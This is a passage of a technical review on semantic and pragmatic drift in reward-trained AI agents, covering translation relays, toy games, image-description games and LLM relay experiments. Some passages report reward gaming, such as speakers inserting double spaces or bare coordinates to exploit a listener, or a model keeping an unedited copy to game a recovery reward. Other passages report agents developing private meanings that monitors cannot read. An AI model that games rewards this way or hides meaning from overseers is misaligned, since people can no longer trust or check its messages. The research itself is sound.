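They suspect that the two kinds of text conflict, with the imitation loss pulling the speaker toward lecture English and the task loss pulling it toward whatever helps with captions. They compared the directions in which the two losses would change the speaker's weights. The directions were unrelated on average early in training, but began to oppose each other when English BLEU collapsed. The supervised variant of seeded iterated learning showed neither the opposition nor the collapse. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the growing conflict could be a symptom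 of the collapse. The researchers also call the exact mechanism unclear.

Supervised self-play would have appeared to preserve English if it had been evaluated only at 100,000 steps. Drift therefore has to be measured throughout training, and a claim that a method prevents it holds only for the number of steps tested. Measuring drift when the German score peaks, as in the table above, doesn't solve this, because the peak may come before or after the English fails.

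In the first paper, Lu and colleagues stopped seeded iterated learning after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary task training. Each time, English BLEU began to drop sharply as soon as they switched, while German BLEU kept rising. Even a speaker that had kept its English for 60,000 steps was not stable without seeded iterated learning, which is another reason to keep measuring drift.

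### Loss in chains of frozen models

Meaning can also be lost without reward training. Before the game, the listener scored 20.12 German BLEU when translating human English captions, but only 15.68 when translating the speaker's English. This 4.4-point gap is transmission loss rather than drift, because reward training had not yet changed the speaker.

Recent work on large language models mostly concerns transmission loss. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, models with seven to nine billion parameters translated English texts into another language and back 100 times, with their weights fixed. A separate model split each result into claims and checked them against the original. On news articles, Llama 3.1 lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. One original article was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs wrote off a passing car. In the version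 produced after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined, and by round 100 a small car was receiving compensation.

The English in that example stays grammatical, so a fluency score would miss the damage. Randomness in word choice seems to cause much of the damage. With almost no randomness, accuracy on the French chain dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilized. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes English–French chains with GPT-4o-mini that settled early, sometimes alternating between two nearly identical versions. According to the literature review in *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), repeated paraphrasing also often ends in such two-step cycles.

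*Lost Before Translation* (2026) tracked 26 pieces of information through chains of AI retellings and found that most losses came early. The main structure survived better than signs of how certain a claim was, so a tentative finding can be presented as settled by the end of the chain.

Stronger models have the problem too, at least on harder tasks. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked 19 models to edit documents and then undo the edits, for example by splitting a ledger into categories and merging it again. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 lost an average of 25 percent of the content over 20 steps. About 80 percent of the damage came from occasional large errors.

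In a longer test with four GPT models, the losses slowed but continued through 100 steps. Early scores did not reliably predict later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91 percent after two steps, but after 20 steps GPT 5 preserved 48 percent and Kimi K2.5 preserved 64 percent.

None of these experiments shows drift caused by reward, because every step uses the same unchanged model. There is less evidence from reward-trained translation. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) gives an example of a reward-trained model that turns "no more available rooms" into "more rooms". Before reward training, the model began the translation plausibly and then became repetitive, so reward training may have introduced the error. But the two models share other failures, and one sentence isn't enough to establish a trend.

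A chain could produce drift if its final result were used as a reward. Laban and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for recovering the original document might learn to leave it unedited, or to attach copies of the original to its output. The model could then recover the document perfectly without ever making the edit the user asked for.

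## Games in which the correct meaning of each word is known

In the translation relay, researchers discovered that "punk" was being used in place of "child" only by reading the messages. English allows too many correct translations for a program to check each word separately. In a small artificial game, the designer can give every word exactly one meaning, and a program can then count how many words keep their meaning through training.

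### Why reward cannot fix the meaning of a word

Suppose a speaker sees a red, green or blue block and sends one word to a listener, which can't see the block and has to pick one of the same colour. At first both use the three words as in English. Then the speaker switches to sending "green" for red, "blue" for green and "red" for blue, and the listener switches to match, so that it picks a red block when it hears "green", and so on.

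| Block shown | English word | Word after relabelling | Block picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | "red" | "green" | Red |
| Green | "green" | "blue" | Green |
| Blue | "blue" | "red" | Blue |

Every word is now wrong, but the listener still picks the right block, so the pair earns the same reward. The rewards match even if the agents make mistakes. If the English-speaking pair mixed up green and blue one time in ten, the relabelled pair would too.

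In general, let $P(m \mid o)$ be the probability that the speaker sends message $m$ after observing $o$, and $Q(a \mid m)$ the probability that the listener responds with action $a$. Let $\pi$ be any one-to-one relabelling. The new speaker sends $\pi(m)$ exactly as often as the old one sent $m$, and the new listener treats $\pi(m)$ as the old one treated $m$. The probability of each action is then

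$$\sum_m P'(\pi(m) \mid o)\, Q'(a \mid \pi(m)) = \sum_m P(m \mid o)\, Q(a \mid m),$$

which is what it was before. Since the reward $R(o, a)$ doesn't depend on the message, the expected reward is unchanged. Three words allow six relabellings, counting the one that changes nothing, and 25 words allow about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$. The game with two buttons described earlier is the smallest case.

English is no easier for a network to represent than the relabelled language, because the relabelled pair can use the English-speaking pair's weights with the rows for each word rearranged. The two pairs are therefore exactly the same size and do equally well on new objects.

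The agents' knowledge of a word at the start of training must therefore be what keeps its meaning from drifting. Two agents that know English well can switch to another code only by passing through a stage in which they misunderstand each other and earn less reward, and training that follows the reward gradient will rarely take them through it. Words that the agents barely know are much less protected from drift.

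The argument no longer holds if the reward also scores the message, or if the listener can't change and so can't undo the relabelling. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) trains a weak speaker with a fluent fixed listener, and notes that a fixed listener largely prevents semantic drift. A model that reads its own reasoning text is both speaker and listener, and Sullivan and Koller report that some terms come to refer to different things in that case too.

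### A toy game with 25 words

Lu and colleagues used a game of this kind before turning to translation. Each object has five properties, each with five possible values, so there are 3,125 possible objects. The vocabulary has 25 words, one for each value of each property, and a correct message names the object's five values in a fixed order. The listener must reconstruct the object from the message.

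The language score is the percentage of the speaker's words that match the dictionary, and the task score is the percentage of properties that the listener reconstructs correctly. For $N$ test objects,

$$\text{LS} = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{o}\sum_{l=1}^{5}\big[s(o)_l = \mathcal{L}(o)_l\big], \qquad \text{TS} = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{o}\sum_{l=1}^{5}\big[r(s(o))_l = o_l\big],$$

where $s(o)$ is the speaker's message, $\mathcal{L}(o)$ the correct message and $r(s(o))$ the object that the listener reconstructs. A bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and as 0 otherwise.

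Suppose one of the properties is colour, and the agents swap the words for red and blue but keep everything else. The listener undoes the swap, so the task score stays at 100 percent. Two of the 25 words are now wrong, so if all values are equally common, the language score falls to 92 percent. This small drop understates the damage, because 40 percent of messages describe a red or blue object and so contain a false word. A person who relied on that word would get the colour wrong.

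The agents could also shuffle the five words within every property. There are $120^5$ ways to do this, about 25 billion, and all of them allow a task score of 100 percent. Their average language score is 20 percent, because a random shuffle of five words leaves one in place on average. A speaker that knows only which words belong to which property can therefore be expected to have a language score of 20 percent.

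Lu and colleagues taught the agents the language from ten objects and then trained them for reward on 30 others, which left about 3,100 for testing. They chose ten because agents that saw more examples solved the game in the correct language, leaving no drift to study. If the ten objects were a random sample, two or three of the 25 words probably applied to none of them.

Both scores were around 65 percent after this first stage. Both rose during unconstrained reward training, and the task score ended above the language score. By then the pair could reconstruct all 30 training objects perfectly, so there was little left to correct through the reward.

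The gap between the scores, $\text{TS} - \text{LS}$, is a lower limit on the share of properties that the speaker conveys with a wrong word, because the share conveyed with a right word can't exceed $\text{LS}$. Lu and colleagues take the gap as a sign of drift. However, the language score rose during training, so on average the speaker moved toward the dictionary. The speaker may never have learned some of the words it got wrong, in which case the agents invented a meaning for them rather than drifting from an old one.

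A clearer case is value 22, whose words they tracked throughout training. After the first stage, the speaker's most probable word for it was word 22, the correct one, but word 21 gradually overtook and then replaced it. Both words belong to the same property, so this resembles calling red things "blue". The published curves don't cover the value that word 21 was supposed to name, so it is unclear whether the two words swapped or word 21 came to stand for both values, which would make the message ambiguous.

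A map of the speaker's language can show whether words have been swapped or one word stands for two values, whereas the language score only counts wrong words. Lu and colleagues drew such maps with a row for each value and a column for each word, so a speaker that follows the dictionary produces a diagonal of dark cells. Swapped words would each still have one dark cell, but off the diagonal, while a word that stands for two values would have two dark cells in its column.

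In the published maps, speakers with higher language scores were closer to the diagonal. A pair that started from random weights used the same words for several values, and its language score was close to zero. But its task score on the test objects was only slightly lower than that of the unconstrained pair that had learned the language first. Presumably the listener could often infer the meaning of a reused word from its position or from the rest of the message.

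### How a weak start can reverse a meaning

Jacob and colleagues define semantic drift as the use of messages in ways that don't fit their original meanings in natural language. In their two-button game, they test for drift in the listener, which must obey each message more than half of the time before training and has drifted if it obeys less than half of the time afterward. The language score of Lu and colleagues checks the speaker instead, but in the two-button game this choice doesn't affect the final result, because both agents end up with the same code.

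In that game, $S$ (the speaker's chance of picking the correct English message) changes at a rate proportional to $L - \tfrac12$, and $L$ (the listener's chance of obeying it) changes at a rate proportional to $S - \tfrac12$. Adding the two rates shows that $S + L - 1$ grows exponentially in magnitude and never changes sign, and subtracting them shows that the difference between $S$ and $L$ shrinks toward zero. The agents therefore become more alike, and the initial sign of $S + L - 1$ determines which code they reach. In the earlier example, with $S = 0.3$ and $L = 0.6$, $L$ falls below one half when $S$ has risen only to about 0.33, and $S$ then starts to fall too.

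The proof uses very simple agents and assumes that training follows the average reward, without sampling noise. It also assumes that the agents learn at the same speed, and the result depends on this. If the speaker in this example learned nine times as fast as the listener, both agents would converge to English under the same kind of equations. A fixed listener is the extreme case, because its learning speed is zero.

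Since the listener starts above one half, drift also requires a speaker that starts below one half, meaning it picks the wrong word more often than the right one. This may have been the case for some of the 25 words in the toy game.

Jacob and colleagues also consider a listener that works with two speakers who have opposite tasks, so a triangle calls for the red button in one task and the blue button in the other. They prove that the listener never drifts if it starts above one half and the two speakers start out identical.

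This works because the effects of the speakers' errors on the listener cancel at first, which gives both speakers time to adapt to the listener's English. Suppose both speakers send "push red" for a triangle 30 percent of the time. The first speaker picks the correct English message 30 percent of the time, and the second picks it 70 percent of the time because its task requires "push blue".

The cancellation depends on the identical start. If the listener starts at 0.6 and the speakers start by picking the correct English message 30 and 50 percent of the time, the same equations end in reversed meanings. The reversed code still earns the maximum reward in both tasks, because a relabelling can apply to two speakers as well as to one. Adding a task changes which code the agents are likely to reach, but the same codes still earn the maximum reward.

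### Orders in a strategy game

Jacob and colleagues also studied drift in MiniRTS, a computer strategy game in which a player gathers resources, trains an army and tries to destroy the opponent's base. The speaker gives orders such as "attack with dragon", and the listener controls every unit. Both agents first imitated 5,392 games in which one person gave the orders and another carried them out. They then trained against opponents that followed fixed rules, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw.

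Some listeners trained with one speaker under the original rules, and others with three speakers, each playing under different rules about which units beat which.

To measure drift, the researchers paired each trained listener with a speaker it had never worked with. The table gives win rates under the original rules. The unfamiliar speaker in the table had only imitated people.

| Listener | Speaker | Win rate | With three times the training |
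|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Imitation only | 30.3% | – |
| Trained with one speaker | Its own partner | 65.7% | 86.9% |
| Trained with one speaker | Imitation only | 48.4% | 59.2% |
| Trained with three speakers | Its own partner | 76.5% | 90.6% |
| Trained with three speakers | Imitation only | 60.7% | 67.2% |

The listener trained with one speaker won 48.4 percent of its games with a speaker that used words as people do. That is well above the 30.3 percent that the pair won before reward training, so much of what the listener had learned still worked with human-like orders. If it had given most words new meanings, it should have done badly.

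Part of the fall from 65.7 to 48.4 percent is probably due to worse orders rather than drift, because the speaker has only imitated people. Comparing the two listeners with the same speaker avoids this problem, and the listener trained with three speakers is 12.3 points better. But it was already 10.8 points better with its own partner, so greater skill could explain nearly all of this advantage. The longer training gives better evidence, because there the listeners differ by only 3.7 points with their own partners but by 8.0 points with the unfamiliar speaker.

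Jacob and colleagues found a similar advantage in three other versions of the game, using speakers that had trained for reward in those versions. In one of them, the listener trained with three speakers won 88.3 percent of its games, while the other listener won 74.8 percent. The listener trained with three speakers won only 33.2 percent when it received random orders, so it depended on what the speaker told it.

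The researchers also ran a test that comes closer to checking each word against its correct meaning. They ordered each listener to train a particular kind of unit and recorded which kind it trained. For each kind, they calculated the probability that the listener trained something else, then added up these probabilities. The total was 2.98 for the listener trained with one speaker and 1.98 for the one trained with three. If the count covers all six kinds of unit, including peasants, the listeners trained the wrong unit about half and a third of the time, respectively.

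These error rates are high, but Jacob and colleagues give no total for the listener before reward training or for the people it imitated, who may also have ignored some orders. The test supports the claim that one listener was further from the literal meanings than the other, but it doesn't show how far either had moved.

Some words shifted more than others. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordmen overall, so a listener that trained spearmen when told to train swordmen did unexpectedly well. The researchers suggest that this made "swordman" drift further from its usual meaning than other words did from theirs.

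If they are right, the new meaning earns more reward for as long as the speaker keeps ordering swordmen, so this is not relabelling, which leaves the reward unchanged. The speaker could get the same army by ordering spearmen, without any change of meaning, but apparently the listener learned to correct a poor order before the speaker learned to give a better one.

### What carries over to natural language

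Lu and colleagues caution against drawing many conclusions from their toy game, since it has no ambiguous words and no realistic word frequencies. The relabelling argument depends on neither, so it applies fully to English, but the language score is much harder to transfer. A speaker that switched from "sofa" to "couch" would lose points without having drifted. One that used "light" correctly for colours but used it to mean "heavy" when describing weights would pass any test that contained only colours.

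*NeLLCom-Lex* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2025) measures word meanings for which there is no single correct answer. Its agents learned English colour words by imitating people, then trained jointly for reward in a game where the listener had to pick one of three colours. After imitation, even the best speakers matched the human word only 79 percent of the time, partly because people use different words for the same colour. The researchers therefore averaged the colours each word referred to and measured how far the agents' average was from the human one, in a colour space where black and white are 100 units apart.

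The mean distance was 14.7 to 20.3 after imitation and 46.2 to 48.4 after reward training. One speaker changed from "olive" to "purple" for a colour a person had called "sage", and from "brown" to "teal" for one a person had called "mauve". The language became more human in other respects. When speakers could see all three colours throughout training, the average number of different words they used rose from 12.7 to 34.5, compared with 49 for people.

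Many of these extra words were ones the speaker hadn't used at all after imitation. Every word counts equally in the mean distance, so poorly learned words may account for much of the increase. Zhang and colleagues don't separate these words from the rest, but that explanation would fit the theory that poorly learned words are the most likely to drift.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with a set of test events. Two agents judge whether a term such as "harmful" applies to each event, and the term passes if they rarely contradict each other. The researchers tested two language models that they had trained to apply content-moderation terms differently, and two of six terms passed. Restricting the models to those two terms lowered disagreement from 5.3 to 2.6 percent.

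This test can find a word that means different things to the two agents. But if both agents had swapped "harmful" and "benign", they would agree on every event and both words would pass. A person would have to take the place of one agent to detect such a swap. The test also covers only single terms, and Schoenegger and colleagues point out that agents might agree on "high" and "risk" but not on "high-risk".

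Changes in how agents use a word are weaker evidence of language drift, because they can occur without the kind of training that causes it. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, tracked which words appeared near each other on MoltBook, a forum for AI agents. By this measure, word meanings shifted about twice as much from week to week as on Reddit, even though the agents had frozen weights and no shared task reward.

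In the closest recent case, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two large language models together (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The first learns to write an English description of an activation, which is a list of numbers from inside a language model. The second learns to reconstruct the activation from that description, so the two could in principle settle on private meanings.

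In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) looked for such meanings in one released pair by having an outside model reword the descriptions. If "kettle" had come to mean a duck, changing it to "teapot" should confuse the listener. Rewording did only 2.1 percent as much damage as substituting a description of a different activation, so this pair probably had no extensive private code.

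The result provides less evidence about individual words. When the outside model changed a description to make one claim false, the listener favoured the original only 60.2 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with 35 cases the difference could be due to chance. A listener that hardly reacts to one false claim might not react to the loss of one private word either.

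## Describing one of two pictures

The speaker describes a target picture. The listener sees the target and one other picture, the distractor, and has to pick the target. Lazaridou and colleagues had people play the listener with each of their speakers, so their experiment can show when a message that works for a trained network fails for a person.

### Pictures and listeners

The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a set of 10,000 synthetic images, each with about six captions such as "Jenny is scared of the bear". The researchers avoided photographs because a photograph's captions often all mention the same thing, which would leave the speaker little choice about what to describe.

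From the test images they made 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 difficult pairs, in which the target and the distractor look more alike. They first tested people on these pairs, using the existing captions. When a caption was picked without regard to the distractor, listeners found the target 92 percent of the time on easy pairs and 81 percent on difficult ones. When the speaker could see the distractor before picking, success rose to 100 and 97 percent. Each condition had only 50 rounds, but it is fairly clear that on difficult pairs a speaker with perfect English that ignores the distractor can expect about 81 percent, and that anything above that has to come from choosing what to mention.

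The network listeners convert the message and both pictures into lists of numbers and pick the picture whose list best matches the message's. Each speaker has its own joint listener. The researchers also trained one fixed listener on human captions. For each target, they used the caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions. The 400 human judgments per speaker all concern the difficult pairs.

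### The speakers

The reward-only speaker starts from random weights and learns only from the joint listener's choices, so it never learns English. Each of its messages is ten symbols long, drawn from a set of 100 meaningless symbols.

The captioning speaker learns only by imitating human captions and sees only the target picture. Its greedy version picks the most probable word at each step, while its sampling version draws 20 captions at random and sends the most probable one.

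Two more speakers start as captioners and then train for reward, one with a KL penalty and one without. They still see only the target, because the captioner takes one picture as input. They can learn to mention details that usually help distinguish pictures, but they can't adapt a message to the specific distractor the listener sees.

Two other speakers imitate captions and train for reward at the same time. The imitation loss is weighted 0.1 for one and 1 for the other.

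The remaining three speakers are rerankers. A captioner with frozen weights proposes 20 captions for the target, and a separate scorer, which sees both pictures, learns from reward which one to send. Let $u_t$ be the target, $u_d$ the distractor and $p(m \mid u_t)$ the captioner's probability for caption $m$. The product-of-experts reranker chooses captions with probability

$$\pi(m) \propto f(m \mid u_t, u_d)\; p(m \mid u_t)^{\lambda},$$

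where $f$ is the learned score. With $\lambda = 0$ the captioner's probability has no influence on the choice among the 20 captions, and with $\lambda = 1$ it has full weight. The noisy-channel reranker uses

$$\pi(m) \propto q(t \mid m, u_t, u_d)\; p(m \mid u_t),$$

where $q$ is the speaker's own estimate of the chance that a listener who reads $m$ will pick the target.

In the earlier example, the target picture shows a girl feeding a duck by a pond, and the distractor shows her flying a kite there. Suppose the captioner gives "A girl is standing by the pond" a probability of 0.3 and "A girl is feeding a duck" a probability of 0.2. The pond caption fits both pictures, so $q$ is 0.5 and the product is 0.15. If $q$ is 0.95 for the duck caption, its product is 0.19, so the speaker ranks it higher even though the captioner gave it a lower probability.

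### The results

In the table, $\log p(m)$ tests for structural drift, while $\log p(m \mid i)$ and word overlap test for semantic drift. Word overlap is given first for single words (ignoring common ones such as "the") and then for three-word sequences. The last three columns give the share of difficult pairs that each listener got right, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Speaker | $\log p(m)$ | $\log p(m \mid i)$ | Overlap, 1 / 3 words | Joint | Fixed | Human |
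|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | – | – | – | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |
| Captioning, sampling | −8.71 | −7.77 | 0.81 / 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Captioning, greedy | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Captioning then reward, no KL penalty | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.33 / 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Captioning then reward, KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.70 / 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
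| Both at once, caption weight 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.78 / 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both at once, caption weight 1 | −10.68 | −10.64 | 0.63 / 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Product of experts, $\lambda = 0$ | −10.18 | −8.79 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Product of experts, $\lambda = 1$ | −8.95 | −7.94 | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Noisy channel | −10.02 | −8.59 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
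| Human caption, random | – | – | – | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Human caption, least overlap with distractor | – | – | – | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

With 400 judgments, sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way for most of the figures from human judges. The researchers report no spread across training runs, so differences of two or three points mean little.

The reward-only speaker did best with its joint listener but was useless to people. This isn't drift, since the speaker had never learned English, but it shows that a task score can be poor evidence of whether a person would understand.

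Reward training made the captioner less useful to people, even when it helped the joint listener. The greedy captioner, which had never played the game, reached 0.77 joint success and 0.78 human success. Reward training without the KL penalty raised joint success to 0.82 but lowered human success to 0.62. One message from the speaker trained this way begins "it is camping camping" and keeps repeating "camping". The KL penalty prevented most of the structural damage, but human success was still only 0.69.

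### Where the scores disagree

The greedy captioner had the best log-likelihood, with or without the image, but the noisy-channel reranker did best with people, scoring 0.86 against the greedy captioner's 0.78. Among the speakers that generate their own text, only the reranker had a statistically significant lead over the greedy captioner. The reranker's typical message was about a quarter as probable as the greedy captioner's, since their values of $\log p(m)$ differ by 1.39.

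A published example suggests why a less probable message can be more useful. For a picture of Jenny wearing a hat, the noisy-channel reranker sent "jenny is wearing a funny hat". The greedy captioner sent "mike is wearing a hat", which is ordinary English but names the wrong child. The word "funny" makes a sentence less probable but may be the detail the listener needs to choose the right picture. This captioner had no reward training, so its mistake is a captioning error, not semantic drift.

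Higher likelihoods also did not bring higher human success for the two speakers trained on captions and reward together. Raising the caption weight from 0.1 to 1 improved $\log p(m)$ from −18.08 to −10.68 and $\log p(m \mid i)$ by even more, but human success was 0.71 with the lower weight and 0.69 with the higher one. The speaker with the lower weight produced messages such as "mike is jenny on the the tent", which is ungrammatical, but a reader can still learn from it that the scene has Mike, Jenny and a tent. Consistent with this, single-word overlap was higher for that speaker (0.78 against 0.63).

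Lazaridou and colleagues conclude from the automatic scores that all their language constraints (the KL penalty, the higher caption weight and $\lambda = 1$) limited drift. The human results support this only for the KL penalty, which came with a gain of seven points. The other two constraints came with drops of two and three points, which are small enough to be due to chance.

Joint success doesn't reliably predict success with people either. The two speakers trained on captions and reward together beat the noisy-channel reranker when paired with their joint listeners, but did at least 15 points worse with people. Even the fluent one scored 21 points lower with people than with its joint listener. That gap could be pragmatic drift, but the speaker's low word overlap suggests that many of its messages were also false or irrelevant. To rule out false or irrelevant messages, a further experiment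 used human-written captions, which are known to be true.

Joint listeners scored 0.74 on randomly chosen human captions, while people scored 0.81. People read the captions better, which can hide a small amount of drift, so the noisy-channel reranker's gap of −0.03 doesn't prove that it had no private conventions.

### "Tree" for "ground"

The product-of-experts reranker sometimes changed the meaning of a word. For one picture it sent "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" to refer to the ground. This happened even though the captioner that generated the sentence was frozen, so its word probabilities could not change.

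The drift can come from selection, because reward can strengthen a wrong word here as it did in the relay, though the scorer learns to choose captions containing the word rather than to write it. The example comes from the version with $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the probability the captioner assigns to a sentence, so the scorer can choose an unlikely and false caption as easily as any other. With $\lambda = 1$, the speaker described the same scene as "mike and jenny are sitting on the ground".

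The noisy-channel reranker may be less prone to this because its scorer compares a caption with each picture separately, then determines which fits better. The product-of-experts scorer first merges the two pictures into a single list of numbers, so it can more easily use a caption as an arbitrary signal for a particular combination of pictures. That would explain why it did better with joint listeners and somewhat worse with people, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

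The evidence for a shift in "tree" is weaker than the evidence for "punk" in the translation relay. Lazaridou and colleagues noticed the shift by reading messages and don't report how often it happened. A captioner can also produce a false sentence by mistake, so a single example may be a bad sample rather than a new convention. The average $\log p(m \mid i)$ for this speaker, −8.79, is only about one unit below the captioner's, so any such changes were either rare or not captured by the score.

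### Which scores predicted human success

For each speaker, the researchers compared the scores of messages that people interpreted correctly with the scores of messages they got wrong. Among the nine speakers with automatic scores, single-word overlap differed significantly between the two groups for six, three-word overlap for five, and $\log p(m)$ for three. The score $\log p(m \mid i)$ did not differ significantly for any of the nine, even though it is the only one of the four computed from the picture.

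One reason may be that $\log p(m \mid i)$ still depends mostly on how ordinary the sentence is. Subtracting $\log p(m)$ removes much of that and leaves a rough estimate of how much the picture raises the message's probability. Using the published averages, the difference is 1.43 for the noisy-channel reranker, 1.39 for the product of experts with $\lambda = 0$, and 0.91 for the greedy captioner, the same order as their results with people. But it is 162 for the speaker that repeated "camping", presumably because neither language model gives sensible probabilities to such text, so the difference is at best a clue to what went wrong with the score.

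None of the four scores predicted which of the noisy-channel reranker's messages would fail. This may be because most of its remaining failures were fluent, true messages that fitted both pictures, a problem these scores can't detect.

Lazaridou and colleagues found that the fixed listener's success rate significantly predicted the human one. Across the nine speakers, the two rates differed by an average of 2.3 percentage points, while the joint listeners' rates differed from the human ones by 11.4 points. This makes sense because the fixed listener sees both pictures, learned from human captions, and could not adapt to the speaker.

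Its accuracy varied by speaker. It overrated the speaker with the KL penalty by eight points and underrated random human captions by nine. A researcher who relied on it alone would have ranked that speaker above the human captions, which people actually understood much better.

### When the fixed listener gives the reward

Because the fixed listener was a good predictor, the researchers retrained four speakers with it in place of the joint listener.

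| Speaker | Human success, joint training | Human success, fixed training | Fixed listener's success, joint training | Fixed listener's success, fixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning then reward, KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Both at once, caption weight 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Product of experts, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Noisy channel | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

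Human success rose for three of the four speakers, though by only one point for the noisy-channel reranker. For two of these three, the fixed listener's success rose more than human success. For the fourth speaker, which trained on captions and reward together, the listener's success rose by nine points while human success fell slightly. The listener's success equalled human success when the listener only evaluated this speaker, but was 12 points higher once the speaker trained to increase it.

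Even with a fixed listener, a speaker can search for messages that the listener interprets differently from how people would. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* describes this as exploiting statistical anomalies in the listener's behaviour.

### Comparable games with larger models

Later speakers started with much better English, and some trained with rewards have communicated better with people than the models they started from. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) used a frozen listener to train a captioner built on the language model GPT-2. The listener was CLIP, which had learned to match images with text from 400 million pairs. It had to pick the captioned picture from a set of 100.

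On Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with their alt texts, the captioner's BLEU score fell from 7.32 to 3.92. Yet when people used its captions to find the target among ten similar pictures, their success rate rose from 36.2 to 47.6 percent. With the original human captions, they succeeded 42.8 percent of the time.

The captioner lost overlap mostly because it moved away from the style of alt text, which often mentions things the picture doesn't show. For one image the human caption was "digital art selected for the #", and the original captioner reproduced it exactly. After reward training the captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". It also used many more colour words. It drifted a long way from the text it first learned, as measured by overlap, but its English became more useful. Its captions weren't always true. It called one avatar a bird, but people still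 found the picture because the caption also mentioned a pink nose.

Fried, Ou and Krojer (2023), in *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning*, tested methods that steer a captioner toward distinctive words without changing its weights. The task was again to find one of ten similar pictures. These methods can't cause drift during training, but they can produce messages that only networks understand.

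| Captions | Network listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Plain captioner | 54.2% | 48.7% |
| Words likely for the target but not the distractors | 77.5% | 54.0% |
| The same method, adjusted for fluency | 73.2% | 63.7% |
| Words chosen with CLIP as listener | 77.3% | 65.7% |
| Written by people | 74.2% | 81.7% |

ALBEF, a separate model used as the network listener, did about equally well with captions from the method that contrasts word probabilities and the one that consults CLIP, but people did almost 12 points better with the CLIP method. Adjusting the contrast method for fluency raised people's success by nearly ten points but lowered ALBEF's. The researchers did not use ALBEF to choose words, but they did use it to set how strongly each unadjusted method favoured distinctive wording, and this was apparently enough to favour captions that only a network could use.

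The results for the plain captioner also match the earlier result about likelihood. People rated its fluency at 4.80 out of 5, slightly above the human captions, but they were worse at picking the right picture from its captions than from any other speaker's.

Larger models still need to be trained with the listener in mind. *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that models often add irrelevant detail and fail to single out the object they describe. Models can also be weak listeners, which is a reason for caution about using them in place of human judges. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that even interpreting a colour description in context was a major challenge for the leading models tested.

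*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) comes closest to repeating the original experiment at a larger scale. A speaker model with seven billion parameters describes one object in a picture, and people who hear the description click on the object they think it describes. Training the speaker against a frozen copy of the same model, with a KL penalty and a reward for each correct choice, raised human success from 75.2 to 86.0 percent, compared with 92.5 percent for human-written descriptions. The trained speaker's descriptions were still much longer than people's, averaging 18.1 words rather than 3.4.

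Other reward schemes led the speaker to exploit the listener. When the speaker was rewarded for each word that moved the listener's guess closer to the target, 53 percent of its descriptions contained double spaces, sometimes in the middle of a word. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the object. This speaker scored higher than the untrained model with a separate network listener (52 against 46 percent), but human success fell slightly, from 75.2 to 73.9 percent. The broken words also caused problems for the speech synthesizer that read the descriptions aloud.

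Under another scheme, the speaker occasionally sent bare coordinates, which the listener could use because it had been trained to point to positions in images. When the researchers removed the KL penalty from one speaker, its reward went up late in training while its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens. These speakers started with far better English than the 2020 captioner and had a listener that couldn't adapt to them, but training for reward could still lead them to send messages that people can't use.

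## True sentences with private meanings

Many of the speakers that did badly with people in the two-picture game also sent ungrammatical or false messages, so their results don't show whether pragmatic drift can occur alone. To test this, Lazaridou and colleagues had the speaker choose from up to five captions that people had written for the target picture, instead of writing its own. Every message was therefore fluent and true of the target, unless the person who wrote it had made a mistake.

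The speaker was the product-of-experts reranker, which receives both pictures and learns from the joint listener's choices which caption to send. Each agent has an image network that converts a picture into a list of numbers. The researchers normally froze these networks while training rerankers for reward, and they froze the listener's "to prevent additional drift". In this experiment, they first let the speaker's image network learn, then let both agents' networks learn.

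| Image networks that kept learning | Joint success | Human success | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Speaker's | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

The joint listener did better and people did worse as more of the pair could change. In the last row, the trained network beat people by eight points at interpreting human-written sentences.

### "Mike has a hat"

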